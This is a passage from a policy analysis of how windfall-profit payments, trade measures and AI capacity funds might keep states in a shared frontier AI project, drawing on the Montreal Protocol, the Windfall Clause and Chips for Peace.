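|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, year to January 2026 | $141.5 billion | 0.12% | $233 million |
| Apple, year to September 2026 | about $153 billion | 0.12% | about $270 million |
| Nvidia, if a year matched its latest quarter | about $310 billion | 0.25% | about $1.8 billion |

For the two completed years, the companies would together owe about $500 million, or six cents for each person alive. The total would be higher if others, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, have also passed the threshold.

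O'Keefe and colleagues meant the clause to raise little in ordinary times. In their 2019 paper, they use "windfall" only for profits that a company could not earn without economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. Apple, which made half of its latest quarter's revenue from iPhones, would owe money only because the brackets apply to profits of every kind.

Nvidia is the more interesting case because it is growing so fast. It reported operating income, which excludes interest and investment gains, of $77.5 billion for the quarter to October, more than double the figure a year earlier. The last row of the table multiplies that quarter by four. Two more years of growth at the same rate would bring this annual figure to about 1% of GWP, although few companies of Nvidia's size have kept growing so quickly. Even then, Nvidia would owe only about $11 billion a year, because the 20% rate applies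 only to profits above 1% of GWP.

Nvidia supplies chips to many competing developers, so it could earn a windfall before any of them did. A clause that only frontier developers had signed would then raise nothing from the most profitable company in the industry.

### Forty-nine dollars each

In O'Keefe and colleagues' main example, the company owes $488 billion in 2060. If the world then has about 10 billion people, an equal split would give each of them $49 a year in 2010 dollars. The world economy in the example produces $26,800 per person, so the dividend would add less than 0.2% to an average income. A company that earned 10% of gross world product would owe enough to pay everyone $485.

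Each recipient would get much more if the money went to only a few. Ten governments could receive $49 billion a year each. Under the equal split, the people of a country of 50 million would receive $2.4 billion a year in total, and a country would need a billion people to receive $49 billion.

These sums have to compete with what countries and companies are willing to spend on AI. Nvidia's customers spent $107.6 billion on its data-centre products in the latest quarter, a rate of about $430 billion a year. That is not far below the $488 billion payment, though the payment is in 2010 dollars and would be larger in today's money.

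### What a defector gives up

A state that leaves a shared project loses its payments, its access to the project's models and perhaps its supply of chips. It must also fund its own rival project. To deter the state from leaving, the payer has to make these losses and the expense of the rival project outweigh whatever the state expects to gain.

Access to the project's models is a weaker bargaining tool when good substitutes are available. The main substitutes are open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone with suitable hardware can then run a copy, and nobody can take it back.

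Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found the day a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on an index covering several years of releases. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights a month earlier.

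Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 tests and found a gap of 4–6 months where the questions were public, but 8–10 months where they were private. Developers can train for a public test, deliberately or not, so the private results may be a better guide. Raschka also notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. A member of a shared project might have access to such models, and leaving would then set it back further than any of these figures suggest.

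The gap was once much wider. SemiAnalysis, which researches chips and AI, gave Llama-2, an open model from 2023, a composite score of 39.9, compared with 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 scored 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o.

An example shows how much the lag matters. Suppose a country of 50 million people expects a rival project to earn it $8 billion a year after costs. If it leaves the shared project, it loses access to models worth $20 billion a year to it and must use an open model in the meantime. Suppose also that each month of lag reduces a model's value by 5%.

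- With a ten-month lag, the switch costs the country $10 billion a year. That is more than the rival would earn, so the country stays without any payment.
- With a three-month lag, the switch costs only $3 billion. The payer has to provide the other $5 billion, about twice what the country's people would receive from the equal worldwide dividend.

Open models can also reduce the money available for payments. Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot charges half as much for the model as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. If customers can get nearly the same quality for half the price, frontier developers will struggle to earn the profits they would share under a Windfall Clause.

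But a small lag also weakens the case for building a rival. A government that wants AI for its hospitals and tax offices can download Kimi instead of running its own frontier project. It would also be safe from another cut-off like Washington's in June 2026. For such a government, open models may do more than a payment could to make a rival project unnecessary.

States that want AI for a military advantage are harder to satisfy. An open model gives them no lead, because everyone else can download it too. Being a few months behind could also matter a great deal if AI were improving quickly. In Gan's racing scenario, the dangerous stretch of development lasts 18 months, so a three-month lag would be a sixth of it.

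### Security and independence

Some of what a state wants from its own AI project has a price. If the state fears losing access to foreign models, it can buy chips, build data centres and keep copies of open models. The cost roughly measures what independence is worth to the state, and a payer could cover it.

No such calculation works for a state that fears a rival will use AI to gain a decisive military advantage. The payment would not protect the state once the rival had that advantage, and the rival could stop paying. The state might therefore refuse any sum. The cost of stability would then have no finite dollar value, and the payer would need to offer something other than money, such as a share in controlling the project.

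Most governments probably fall between these cases. They accept some dependence on foreign suppliers and allies, and their finance and defence ministries may disagree about how much. A payment could strengthen the side that already opposed an expensive national project, even if it could not persuade a government that saw the project as a matter of survival.

### When the payer is already a member

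Whatever its size, the fund has to add new money to the bargain. In the three-state example, a fund of 20 taken from the project's own 100 still leaves the members 20 short of the 120 they need.

When the company and its host state both belong to the shared project and count the company's profits among their gains, the fund moves money from one member to another. The same is true if the host government taxes its AI companies to pay for a global dividend.

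An internal fund cannot make up for a project that earns too little, but it can help if the project earns enough and the money is divided badly. Suppose any two of the three states could earn only 60 by leaving together, so a total of 90 is enough to keep all three in. If A, the host, takes 70 of the project's 100 and leaves B and C with 15 each, B and C will do better by leaving and sharing 60. If A pledges 15 to each of the others, the three states get 40, 30 and 30, and nobody gains by leaving.

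### When shareholders pay

A company's shareholders may not be parties to the bargain. Suppose the 100 counts only the three states' gains, and the company earns another 40 for investors who have no say in whether a state defects. A windfall clause that moves 20 of that 40 from the investors to the states raises the states' total to 120.

The version of the clause that pays in shares fits this case most clearly, because the other shareholders bear the cost. Shareholders already receive large sums. Nvidia paid its shareholders $28.1 billion in the latest quarter through dividends and share buybacks, about sixty times what the brackets would take from a quarter's profits at the present rate.

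Some of the shareholders' loss would fall on the host state. If half of them lived there, and its government treated their losses as its own, a pledge of 20 would add only 10 to the bargain. The host would also lose tax revenue. If a company could deduct the whole $488 billion from its taxable income, the US government would in effect pay about a fifth of it, or about $100 billion at the current 21% rate.

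States that leave must also be unable to get the shareholders' money. If two states could defect and collect 20 in tax from the shareholders of their own rival company, they could earn 100 together instead of 80. The three members would then need 150 in total to stay, but they would have only 120 even with the pledge. This is a serious problem for the argument that windfall profits come from outside, because any state that could build a profitable rival could probably tax it.

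### When somebody uninvolved pays

A philanthropy or an uninvolved state comes closest to the external payer that Bachrach and colleagues had in mind. Money from either adds to the total if the members would not have received it anyway. An uninvolved state might pay because a war or an AI disaster would harm it too, but it would prefer that another state pay.

Such payers may also be hard to find. Norway's fund could provide $20 billion a year by spending 1% of its value, but a state with that much money could help finance a rival project and might ask for a payment of its own. A philanthropy worth $100 billion could provide $5 billion a year by spending 5% of its assets, just enough for the one country in the earlier example. Much of the largest new philanthropic wealth consists of shares in AI companies, so it would shrink if those companies did badly.

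Francesco Fuso Nerini considers several of these sources in a paper summarised by Oxford's Environmental Change Institute. He supports windfall taxes and public wealth funds, but warns that national borders often limit them, and suggests adding voluntary contributions from leading AI companies. He also proposes paying people across borders for verified social and environmental work, partly with philanthropic money. These ideas are meant to spread AI's gains, and for that purpose it matters much less whether the money comes from members or outsiders.

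The table shows where the money in the main proposals would come from and what it would do in the three-state example.

| Proposal | Who gives up the money | Effect on the bargain |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | Shareholders, and the host through lost tax | Adds money if the host does not count the profits as its own and defectors could not tax similar ones |
| Equal Right's levies | AI companies and their customers, through taxes that states collect | Mostly moves money between members |
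| Bostrom's open investment | The foreign buyers, who pay market price | Adds nothing when they buy |
| Sanders fund | Shareholders | Adds to the American share, and helps others only if the United States takes less elsewhere |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | Shareholders | Add money if the founders choose to spend it on member states |
| Capacity funds | Governments or philanthropies | Add money only if the donors are not members |

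### Whether avoiding a race pays for itself

In the coalition game, the 100 already includes everything the members gain by working together. A supporter of an internal fund could argue that a shared project prevents a dangerous race and that this benefit is large enough to pay everyone, but the argument works only if whoever arrived at the 100 left out the value of avoiding a disaster or ignored the danger that defectors would face.

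That danger could make a large difference. Suppose the shared project is completely safe, but any defection starts a race with a chance p of a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing. A pair that leaves can then expect only 80 × (1 − p), and the three members need

120 × (1 − p)

to stay together. This falls to 100 when p is one in six. If the states believed that defection carried at least a 17% risk of disaster, they would stay without any outside money. Both of Gan's racing scenarios put the risk higher than that.

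The benefit of avoiding a disaster reaches every member automatically, so nobody has to collect or transfer it. But it deters a state from leaving only if that state believes its departure would cause the danger. A government that thinks it could build AI more safely than the shared project will not be deterred, and neither will one that expects a race whatever it does.

The reply is also weaker if the shared project is dangerous. Suppose it carries a 20% risk of disaster, and defection would raise the risk to 25%. The members can expect 80 if they stay together, while any pair can expect 60 by leaving. Keeping all three would take 90, since every pair must get at least 60, so the project would still be 10 short.

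## Making payment depend on staying in

Money deters a state from leaving a shared project only if the state would lose that money by leaving. Let s be what the state gets from the project itself, and T the payment it receives as a member. Let o be its outside option, and K whatever part of the payment it would keep after defecting. The state stays if

s + T ≥ o + K,

which is the same as

T − K ≥ o − s.

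The left side is the money the state loses by defecting, and the right side is what it would gain by defecting if nobody paid it.

In the earlier example, a country of 50 million people could run a rival project. The shared project's models are worth $20 billion a year to it. If it leaves and uses open models that are three months behind, it gets $17 billion a year from those models and $8 billion from its rival project, for a total of $25 billion. The table shows, in billions of dollars a year, how different payments change its choice.

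| Payment | If it stays | If it leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 2.4, kept after leaving | 22.4 | 27.4 | 5 |
| 2.4, lost by leaving | 22.4 | 25 | 2.6 |
| 5, half of it kept | 25 | 27.5 | 2.5 |
| 5, all of it lost | 25 | 25 | 0 |

The $2.4 billion is what the country's people would receive from the equal worldwide dividend. If they receive it whether their government stays in or leaves, it cancels out when comparing the two choices.

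A government that hides a rival AI project for two years may collect two more years of payments, even if the payer intends to cut off defectors. If the government thinks it has an even chance of never being caught, the threat of losing $5 billion is an expected loss of only $2.5 billion, and the payer would have to offer $10 billion to raise the expected loss to $5 billion. Escrow, which Justen mentions in *Sharing the AI Windfall*, would help with the delay in detection. A neutral party would hold each payment for two years and release it only if inspectors had found no rival project by then.

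Kerr (1995), in *Adverse Selection and Participation in International Environmental Agreements*, modelled a group of rich countries that pays a poorer country to cut pollution. The poorer country has to prefer the deal both when it signs and after the rich countries have cut their own pollution, when it could enjoy the cleaner air and do nothing. In the model, the rich countries therefore pay only after the poorer one has cut its pollution. A signing bonus could persuade a country to join a shared AI project, but would give it no reason to stay once the bonus had been paid.

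### When an unconditional share still deters

A state that is paid a share of the leading company's profits can lose money by starting a rival project, even if the payer has set no conditions. Suppose the state has a permanent right to 1% of those profits, which are $1 trillion a year. It receives $10 billion. If its rival project reduces the profits by a fifth, it receives $8 billion, so defecting costs it $2 billion a year.

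This is the best argument for unconditional payments. As with the foreign shareholders in Bostrom's model, nobody has to rule on defection. But the loss is small beside what a rival might earn. The leader has lost $200 billion a year, and if the rival captured just a tenth of that as profit, it would gain $20 billion, ten times what its owner had lost. Even the country in the table, which gains only $5 billion by leaving, would still come out $3 billion ahead. A share of profits deters a state only if

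share × the leader's lost profits ≥ the state's gain from leaving,

so that country would need a 2.5% share.

The 2020 Windfall Clause would deter a rival project far less. If the company's profits fell from $1,000 billion to $800 billion, its payment would drop by only $2 billion, because at the present size of the world economy both figures fall in the band where it pays 1% of each additional dollar. If the payment were split equally among everyone in the world, a country of 50 million people would lose about $12 million a year.

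Profit shares work better on groups of countries. If thirty countries each hold 1% and plan a rival project together, they stand to lose $60 billion in total. If only one of them plans it, the other twenty-nine stand to lose $58 billion and have good reason to dissuade it. But the incentive weakens if a country expects someone else to build a rival anyway, since the profits would then fall whatever it did.

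A dividend might also make people less eager for a national project. A government may gain politically from building a rival, but a promise to break a foreign monopoly appeals less to voters who already share in its profits. The historical evidence for this is indirect. Justen cites the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme that helped Western Europe recover after the Second World War and steadied a region that might have produced new conflicts. But Western Europe also had American military protection, so it is hard to know how much the aid contributed to that stability.

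In the negotiations over the ozone layer, developing countries were reluctant to limit their growth because of a problem they had not caused, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), and very few joined until rich countries offered money. Because that money came with conditions, the case suggests that payment can win over countries that have a grievance, but not that unconditional payment would be enough.

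### Deciding who has defected

A conditional payment needs a definition of defection that an inspector can apply. Opening a national frontier laboratory outside the common rules would plainly count. It is less clear how to treat a country that rents a data centre to a foreign customer who turns out to be training a rival model, or one whose universities improve a downloaded copy of Kimi. A limit on the computing power used in training would settle many cases, but somebody would have to measure that computing power, and a government with military aims would try to hide it.

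The payer should not decide whether the country has broken the agreement, because in the example it would save $5 billion a year by ruling that it had. Penalties should be smaller for small breaches than for large ones, because a country that has already lost its whole payment has no further reason to comply.

### Paying for threats

People who are paid to stop doing something harmful may do more of it first. The Kyoto Protocol, a climate treaty, let factories in developing countries earn credits for reducing their emissions, including emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product of making a refrigerant. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett 2008) cites Michael Wara's finding that factories could earn almost twice as much from the credits as from selling the refrigerant. This gave them a reason to make more refrigerant just to earn credits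 for dealing with the by-product. Wara estimated that phasing out the gas directly would have cost less than €100 million and saved €4.6 billion.

A government could announce a frontier AI programme, build part of a data centre and wait to be offered money to stop. The payer could prevent this by refusing to pay any state that had no serious programme on some past date, since starting one now would not qualify a state for payment. But the payer then couldn't offer money to a state that became capable later.

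States with real programmes can exaggerate them. Suppose eight states would each gain $2 billion a year by leaving, and two others would each gain $8 billion. If the payer knew how much each state would gain, it could keep all ten for $32 billion a year. If it cannot tell, and all ten claim to need $8 billion, it has to pay $80 billion a year or risk losing the two with the strongest programmes.

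Kerr's model suggests two ways to limit this. One is to offer a choice of contracts in which a larger payment requires a larger cut in pollution, so that each country's choice reveals how cheaply it can cut. An AI version might pay more to states that put more chips under international control, which a state with few chips could not do. The other is to have countries sign before they know their own costs, when they have nothing to hide. In Kerr's version each country pays to join, and Kerr accepts that asking poor countries for a large payment in return for uncertain money later would be politically difficult.

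### Free riders

Even if states are honest, paying only those that could build a rival AI project leaves out most poor countries. If the payer instead gives every state the same amount, much of the money goes to states that would have stayed in anyway.

A slower race makes every country safer, including those outside the project that have accepted no rules. A free rider with no AI developer of its own does little immediate harm, but developers that want to escape the rules could move there.

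Donors are similarly tempted to let others pay. Bayer and Urpelainen (2013), in *Funding Global Public Goods*, model recipients who demand payment for projects that benefit everyone. They find that donors rely on a joint fund when their preferences are fairly similar, among other conditions. If the United States cared much more than its allies about preventing a rival project, it might have to pay alone.

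### Governments and their citizens

A government decides whether to start a rival project, but a dividend goes to its people. If the government values a dollar paid to its citizens at 20 cents, a $5 billion dividend counts as $1 billion in its decision, and the payer would need a $25 billion dividend to have the effect of $5 billion valued in full. Elected governments probably care more, since each person in the example would lose $100 a year if the project went ahead. Paying the government directly avoids this problem, but rulers could steal the money or spend it on weapons.

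Stopping a dividend also punishes people for a choice they may have had no part in. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and colleagues warn that suddenly withdrawing benefits could leave a country more vulnerable than before, because it had planned on receiving them. They also worry about conditions that keep countries dependent, such as a restriction on developing competing AI models, which is very close to what a stabilizing payment requires.

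The payer might not carry out the threat anyway. Barrett observes that punishments typically become less credible as they become more severe, and few governments would want to be seen taking money from some of the poorest people in the world.

One compromise is to pay citizens an unconditional dividend and give their government a separate payment that it can lose. The dividend doesn't deter defection, so it adds to the cost. In the example, the payer would need $2.4 billion for the people on top of the $5 billion for the government.

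### The Montreal Protocol's fund

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best working example of payments that support shared restraint. It phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, mainly the CFCs once common in refrigerators and aerosols. The rich countries that negotiated it saw that their own cuts would achieve little if developing countries expanded production. India and China, which had nearly 40% of the world's people, made clear they would not join without money. In 1990 the members agreed to set up the Multilateral Fund, with $160 million for its first three years and another $80 million to cover India and China.

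The Fund pays developing countries the "agreed incremental costs" of giving up the chemicals, meaning the extra costs that bring them no commercial benefit. These include new equipment, patents, retraining and lost production capacity. A committee of seven developed and seven developing countries approves each project. If it cannot reach a consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of each group, so neither donors nor recipients can approve a project on their own.

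Paying for conversion gives a defector little it could use to break the rules, because equipment for making CFC-free refrigerators does not help a country produce CFCs. It also leaves less room for extortion than a payment based on what a country could gain by refusing. But costs are hard to observe, and Kerr thinks some countries probably received more than they needed. Large countries and partly foreign-owned firms got most of the projects in the first three years. For AI, paying only incremental costs would also cover too little. A fund might pay for cancelled contracts and idle data centres, but a state that gave up a rival project would mainly lose future profits and power.

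The treaty is lenient with members that break its rules. A country that misses its targets can report itself to a committee of ten members, which looks for a friendly solution and makes recommendations to the full membership. The members can then offer help, issue a caution or, arguably, suspend the country. When they considered breaches by Latvia, Lithuania and Russia in 1997, they mainly concluded that international funders should look favourably on helping those countries. Offering help makes sense when a country cannot afford to comply, but it would be a poor response to a government that had deliberately built a rival AI project, since breaking the rules would bring in more money.

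Members banned imports of the main CFCs from countries outside the treaty in 1990 and exports to those countries in 1993, and then banned imports from them of products containing these CFCs. In terms of the test, the Fund raised what a country received as a member, and the trade bans lowered its outside option.

The trade threat affected South Korea most clearly. By 1990 it made about half of the ozone-depleting chemicals it used and could probably have become self-sufficient. By early estimates, replacing these chemicals would cost far more than the Fund was likely to provide. But the treaty threatened Korea's access to American and European markets, and Korea, which had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, joined in 1992.

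The following year, members dropped a plan to restrict goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as many electronics, because the traces were too hard to detect. A ban on goods designed with a rival's AI would have the same problem.

### Money or trade?

Researchers disagree about how much each incentive contributed. Barrett calls the trade restriction the main one and argues that the threat of it alone was enough to change countries' behaviour. Kerr argues that sanctions and diplomatic pressure could not have coerced countries as large as India and China, and that some small trading nations may have joined at a loss.

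The OECD says the effects can't be separated but describes a plausible sequence in which the Fund was critical to bringing in India and China, and their joining left so little of the world market outside that almost everyone else had to follow. By 1997, 163 countries had joined, and the 24 that had not contained only about 120 million people. India seems to have responded to both incentives. It signed in 1992 as its potential export market shrank and members promised to help with its costs, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*.

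These accounts are consistent if money mattered most to countries with large home markets and the trade bans mattered most to countries that depended on exports. For AI, a state with its own chips and customers would be more like India or China, and one that imported its chips would be more like Korea. But a threat to withhold chips may be less credible than the ozone bans were. Barrett thinks those bans were credible because they helped the countries that imposed them, by stopping production from moving to non-members, but a country that refuses to sell chips loses revenue.

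The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, says members have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. The Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026) reports that almost all members have also met their first targets for HFCs, a group of greenhouse gases that the treaty has covered since a 2016 amendment.

The Fund has also been cheap. By December 2025 it had authorised $4.38 billion for 10,363 projects in 144 countries, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Replenished Funding, Renewed Ambition*. That is less than the payer in the example would need for one country in one year. It helped that substitutes for CFCs turned out to be cheaper than expected, and that the companies making CFCs were the best placed to sell them. A state that wants frontier AI for its armed forces has no such substitute.

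The Fund still depends on donors' generosity every three years. Its budget was between $450 million and $573 million in each period from 1994 to 2023, then rose to $965 million for 2024–2026, according to the Multilateral Fund. During the negotiations for 2027–2029, allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported an expert panel's estimate that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the members agreed on $695 million, of which only $360 million was new money. The Secretariat calls the support adequate. A development fund can respond to a small budget by delaying projects, but a stabilizing payment can't be delayed in this way.

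Verification is also unfinished. At the same meeting, members discussed why the amount of HFC-23 observed in the atmosphere does not match what countries report, and adopted a decision encouraging countries to share data voluntarily. A secret AI training run would be harder to verify because it would leave no trace in the atmosphere for scientists to measure.

### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, proposes the kind of conditions that the 2020 Windfall Clause lacked. The United States and its allies would lead a group of states that made three commitments:

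- They would regulate frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes.
- Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, especially with members in the Global South.
- They would work together to keep high-risk AI away from non-members, mainly by controlling exports of chips and access to cloud computing.

The benefits would compensate members for the burden of regulation. They could include cheap access to AI models, computing power for running them, training or cash, and recipient countries would take the lead in deciding what they wanted. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from frontier hardware and software. That would make leaving less attractive. O'Keefe also warns against letting a defector keep shared chips or model weights, and wants benefits to be "robust to their defection". In the test, that means keeping K close to zero.

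Members could still have their own frontier developers, provided those developers met the common safety standards. Chips for Peace targets unregulated projects rather than national ones, so a government that cares about national prestige might accept it more easily than an outright ban.

Experts from a central body would inspect members, and members would also review each other, as they do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. O'Keefe admits that nobody knows whether this could work at an acceptable cost. It would probably work best if private companies did most frontier development, because a government is less likely to be strict with its own project. O'Keefe also leaves open how to fund the scheme and how large the benefits should be, although the benefits would have to compete with Chinese offers of technology with fewer rules.

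Belfield's 2025 proposal has a similar condition. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a country could not import advanced chips until an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Because the reward is permission to buy chips, the scheme would need much less money than a dividend.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) advises the US government rather than proposing a treaty. It recommends helping other countries get useful AI applications so they need less frontier computing power of their own. It also recommends continuing American data centre partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States.

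Threatening to withhold chips works least well on China, the state most able to build a rival. In 2025 the United States already barred China from receiving its most powerful AI chips (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so expulsion could not take those chips away. To deter China in this way, the members would first have to give it a benefit it would not want to lose.

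## Funds that pay in AI capacity instead of cash

Chips for Peace would let members take some of their benefits as computing power or access to models. Many governments would prefer these to cash, because money cannot buy advanced chips if the states that control them refuse to sell. But a country can use the computing power or model access to build its own AI, perhaps as part of a rival project.

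### Three things to share

Clare and colleagues divide benefit sharing into three forms. The first is sharing the resources for building AI, such as computing power, data, skilled people and knowledge of how to train models. Governments could pool computing power, as European states pool money for particle physics at CERN, or subsidize cloud computing for developers in poor countries. The second is widening access to finished systems, for example through lower prices in poorer countries. The third is sharing money, which could come from company profits, larger aid budgets or a fund that buys shares in AI companies and pays dividends abroad.

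The best form of payment depends on the motive. Cash, resources and access could all help economic growth. A country that wants technological self-determination, meaning the ability to develop, adopt and regulate technology to suit its own needs, would benefit most from resources. Cash would let it choose what to buy but might give it no part in developing AI. A leading state looking for allies has reason to prefer giving access, because it can attach safety rules and win customers for its own companies.

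Clare and colleagues also list five obstacles. Sharing may be unnecessary if markets spread AI anyway, and people in more than 150 countries have already downloaded open models hundreds of millions of times. Companies may refuse to give up profits. Wider access could put dangerous capabilities in more hands. Rivalry between the United States and China limits what either will share and with whom. Finally, a country that relies on shared AI is easier to coerce.

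Sharing could also make a race worse. A state far behind the leaders may not compete, but it may decide to enter if shared technology narrows the gap and improves its chance of winning. Clare and colleagues take this point from a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe. The effect of sharing on a race therefore depends on what a donor gives as well as how much.

### The United Nations fund

The best-known capacity fund is still a proposal. In September 2024, *Governing AI for Humanity*, a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, recommended a global fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". That month, UN members also adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. One of its clauses, reproduced in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, asked the Secretary-General to find voluntary ways to pay for AI capacity.

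The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (July 2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from tier 0, which have little computing power or expertise, to tier 4, which develop leading models. A Global Fund for AI with $1–3 billion would help a group of tier 0 countries reach tier 1 within two to four years. A typical tier 1 country has a national AI strategy, some basic computing equipment in its universities or government, and a few trial projects in areas such as health and farming. That is a modest aim, but 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

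Governments and foundations would provide most of the money. Large technology platforms might add between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of their transactions. Raising $3 billion this way would require $6 trillion of transactions at the higher rate or $30 trillion at the lower one. The report's model is an airline ticket charge that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, so a similar charge might take two decades to fill the fund. Other suggestions include selling bonds backed by donors' future payments, as the vaccine alliance Gavi does, and cancelling a country's debts if it spends the same amount on AI.

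António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, adopted the top of the range. In February 2026, he told governments meeting in India that the target was $3 billion, less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). For Apple, it would be about 0.6%. In July, he said he would shortly send the General Assembly his recommendations for the fund (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*). By then, more than 20 countries had nominated centres for a related network to share training and expertise. As far as is publicly known, no donor had pledged money to the fund by early December, and it had not opened. The second Global Dialogue, where governments might negotiate over the fund, will meet in New York in May 2027 (Center on International Cooperation, *The UN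 Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*, 2026).

Even with its full $3 billion, the fund would have almost no effect on rival projects. Divided equally among the 92 countries that the UN classes as vulnerable, the money comes to about $33 million each, which Nvidia's data-centre business takes in roughly every forty minutes. That is too little to build frontier AI, and the countries able to build it would receive nothing. Payments might depend on results, such as the number of people a country trains, but not on staying out of a rival project. The UN could hardly add that condition, because its members include the governments on both sides of the rivalry.

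### Competing offers

The United Nations report mentions a $60 billion fund that an African AI summit resolved to create in early 2025, but warns that several such announcements do not identify the source of the money. Even if the fund reached every African country, 48 vulnerable countries elsewhere might still be left out.

Current AI, a partnership of governments, foundations and companies, began at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 with $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years. It supports AI in the public interest, including open data and tools. Anyone can use open tools, so a country could still use them even if it joined a rival project. The India summit a year later produced the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources.

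The American and Chinese offers are more about getting countries to choose a side. Clare and colleagues report that in 2024 the United States announced $100 million for AI access and training in developing countries. The Trump administration has since focused more on exports, and in July 2025 it ordered a programme to promote packages of American chips, models and applications abroad. China published an action plan for AI capacity building in September 2024 and promised developing countries ten training courses by the end of 2025.

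China also proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement a year later, according to *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) from Xinhua, a Chinese state news agency. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South. Its stated aims are AI that is beneficial, safe and fair. Xinhua gives no figure for what members will receive.

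Each side's offer makes the other's less effective. Suppose the United States gives a country computing power worth $5 billion a year on condition that it stays on the American side. If China offers $4 billion on the same terms, changing sides costs the country only $1 billion. The United States would have to raise its offer to $9 billion to make leaving as costly as before, and China could then raise its own. If the country can take both packages, as Kazakhstan may hope to do by joining both blocs, neither payment deters it from joining the other side.

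Having two suppliers may still discourage other countries from building their own frontier models. A country has less need for one if it can turn to China when the United States cuts it off, or to the United States when China does. Competing offers therefore seem more likely to produce two large blocs than a dozen national projects. Having fewer developers would reduce the pressure to race, since in Gan's model each additional lab makes the others race harder. But the two strongest rivals would remain, and they would have more customers to help pay for their race.

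A joint American and Chinese fund would avoid the bidding, but it seems unlikely. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that at the UN Security Council in September 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned that talks on AI must not "drift toward global governance", while China took the opposite position. The two governments have, however, reached a narrow deal on AI incidents.

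### What a leaver keeps

A payer can stop sending cash, but it cannot easily recover a data centre that it has built in another country. The earlier test for conditional payments applies here with one change. Let m be the yearly value of the capacity to a state that stays in the shared project, and k the value of whatever part of it the state would still have after leaving. Only the difference between them deters, so the state stays if

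m − k ≥ o − s,

where o − s is, as before, the state's gain from leaving without any payment.

A state that leaves the project can keep at most the cash it was paid, but any AI capacity it received may become more valuable to it after it leaves. For example, it could use chips that had been processing tax returns to train a frontier model.

One country would gain $5 billion a year by leaving if nobody paid it. The table shows, in billions of dollars a year, what happens if the payer gives that country capacity that would be worth $5 billion to a member.

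| Capacity | Worth if the country stays | Worth if it leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| The payer can withdraw all of it | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| The country keeps most of it | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| The country keeps it and needs it for a rival | 5 | 7 | 7 |

In the last row, the payer has spent $5 billion a year and made defection more attractive than if it had given nothing.

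The problem grows over time because capacity accumulates. After ten years of training programmes, a country has ten classes of engineers, and the payer can withhold only future classes. A government might stay in the project while it is learning and leave once it has learned enough. To prevent this, the payer would have to keep future deliveries valuable compared with what it has already handed over.

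### From model access to model weights

The forms of capacity below run roughly from what a defector would lose most completely to what it would keep.

| Form | What the payer can withdraw | What the leaver keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a model over the internet | All further use | Software built with the model, and saved answers that could help train another |
| Computing power hosted abroad | All further use | Its own data and any models it has already downloaded |
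| Chips inside the country | Replacements, repairs and software updates | Working chips, for some years |
| Trained staff | Future courses | Their skills, unless they emigrate |
| Model weights | Later versions | A complete working copy |

Threatening to withdraw a benefit does little to deter a country that can easily replace it. A country that loses access to a frontier model can download an open one, which was worth 85% as much in the earlier example. Large amounts of computing power are much harder to replace, so hosted computing might deter a defector better than model access, even though both are easy to cut off. Model access would be a stronger incentive if it covered systems that developers had not released to anyone else.

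Chips fall in the middle because they become outdated. A government can seize a data centre on its own territory, but it will need new chips within a few years to stay near the frontier. A chip that its maker could switch off remotely would work more like hosted computing, though few governments would want their hospitals to depend on one.

The order of the last two forms, weights and engineers, depends on how long ago the country left. Weights are the most useful on the first day, since a country can run them without knowing how to train a comparable model. If each month of lag removes 5% of their original value, as before, they lose 60% in a year, while good engineers may become more valuable. Weights also put the whole project at risk because one member could give a copy to every rival, whereas an engineer can only work in one place at a time.

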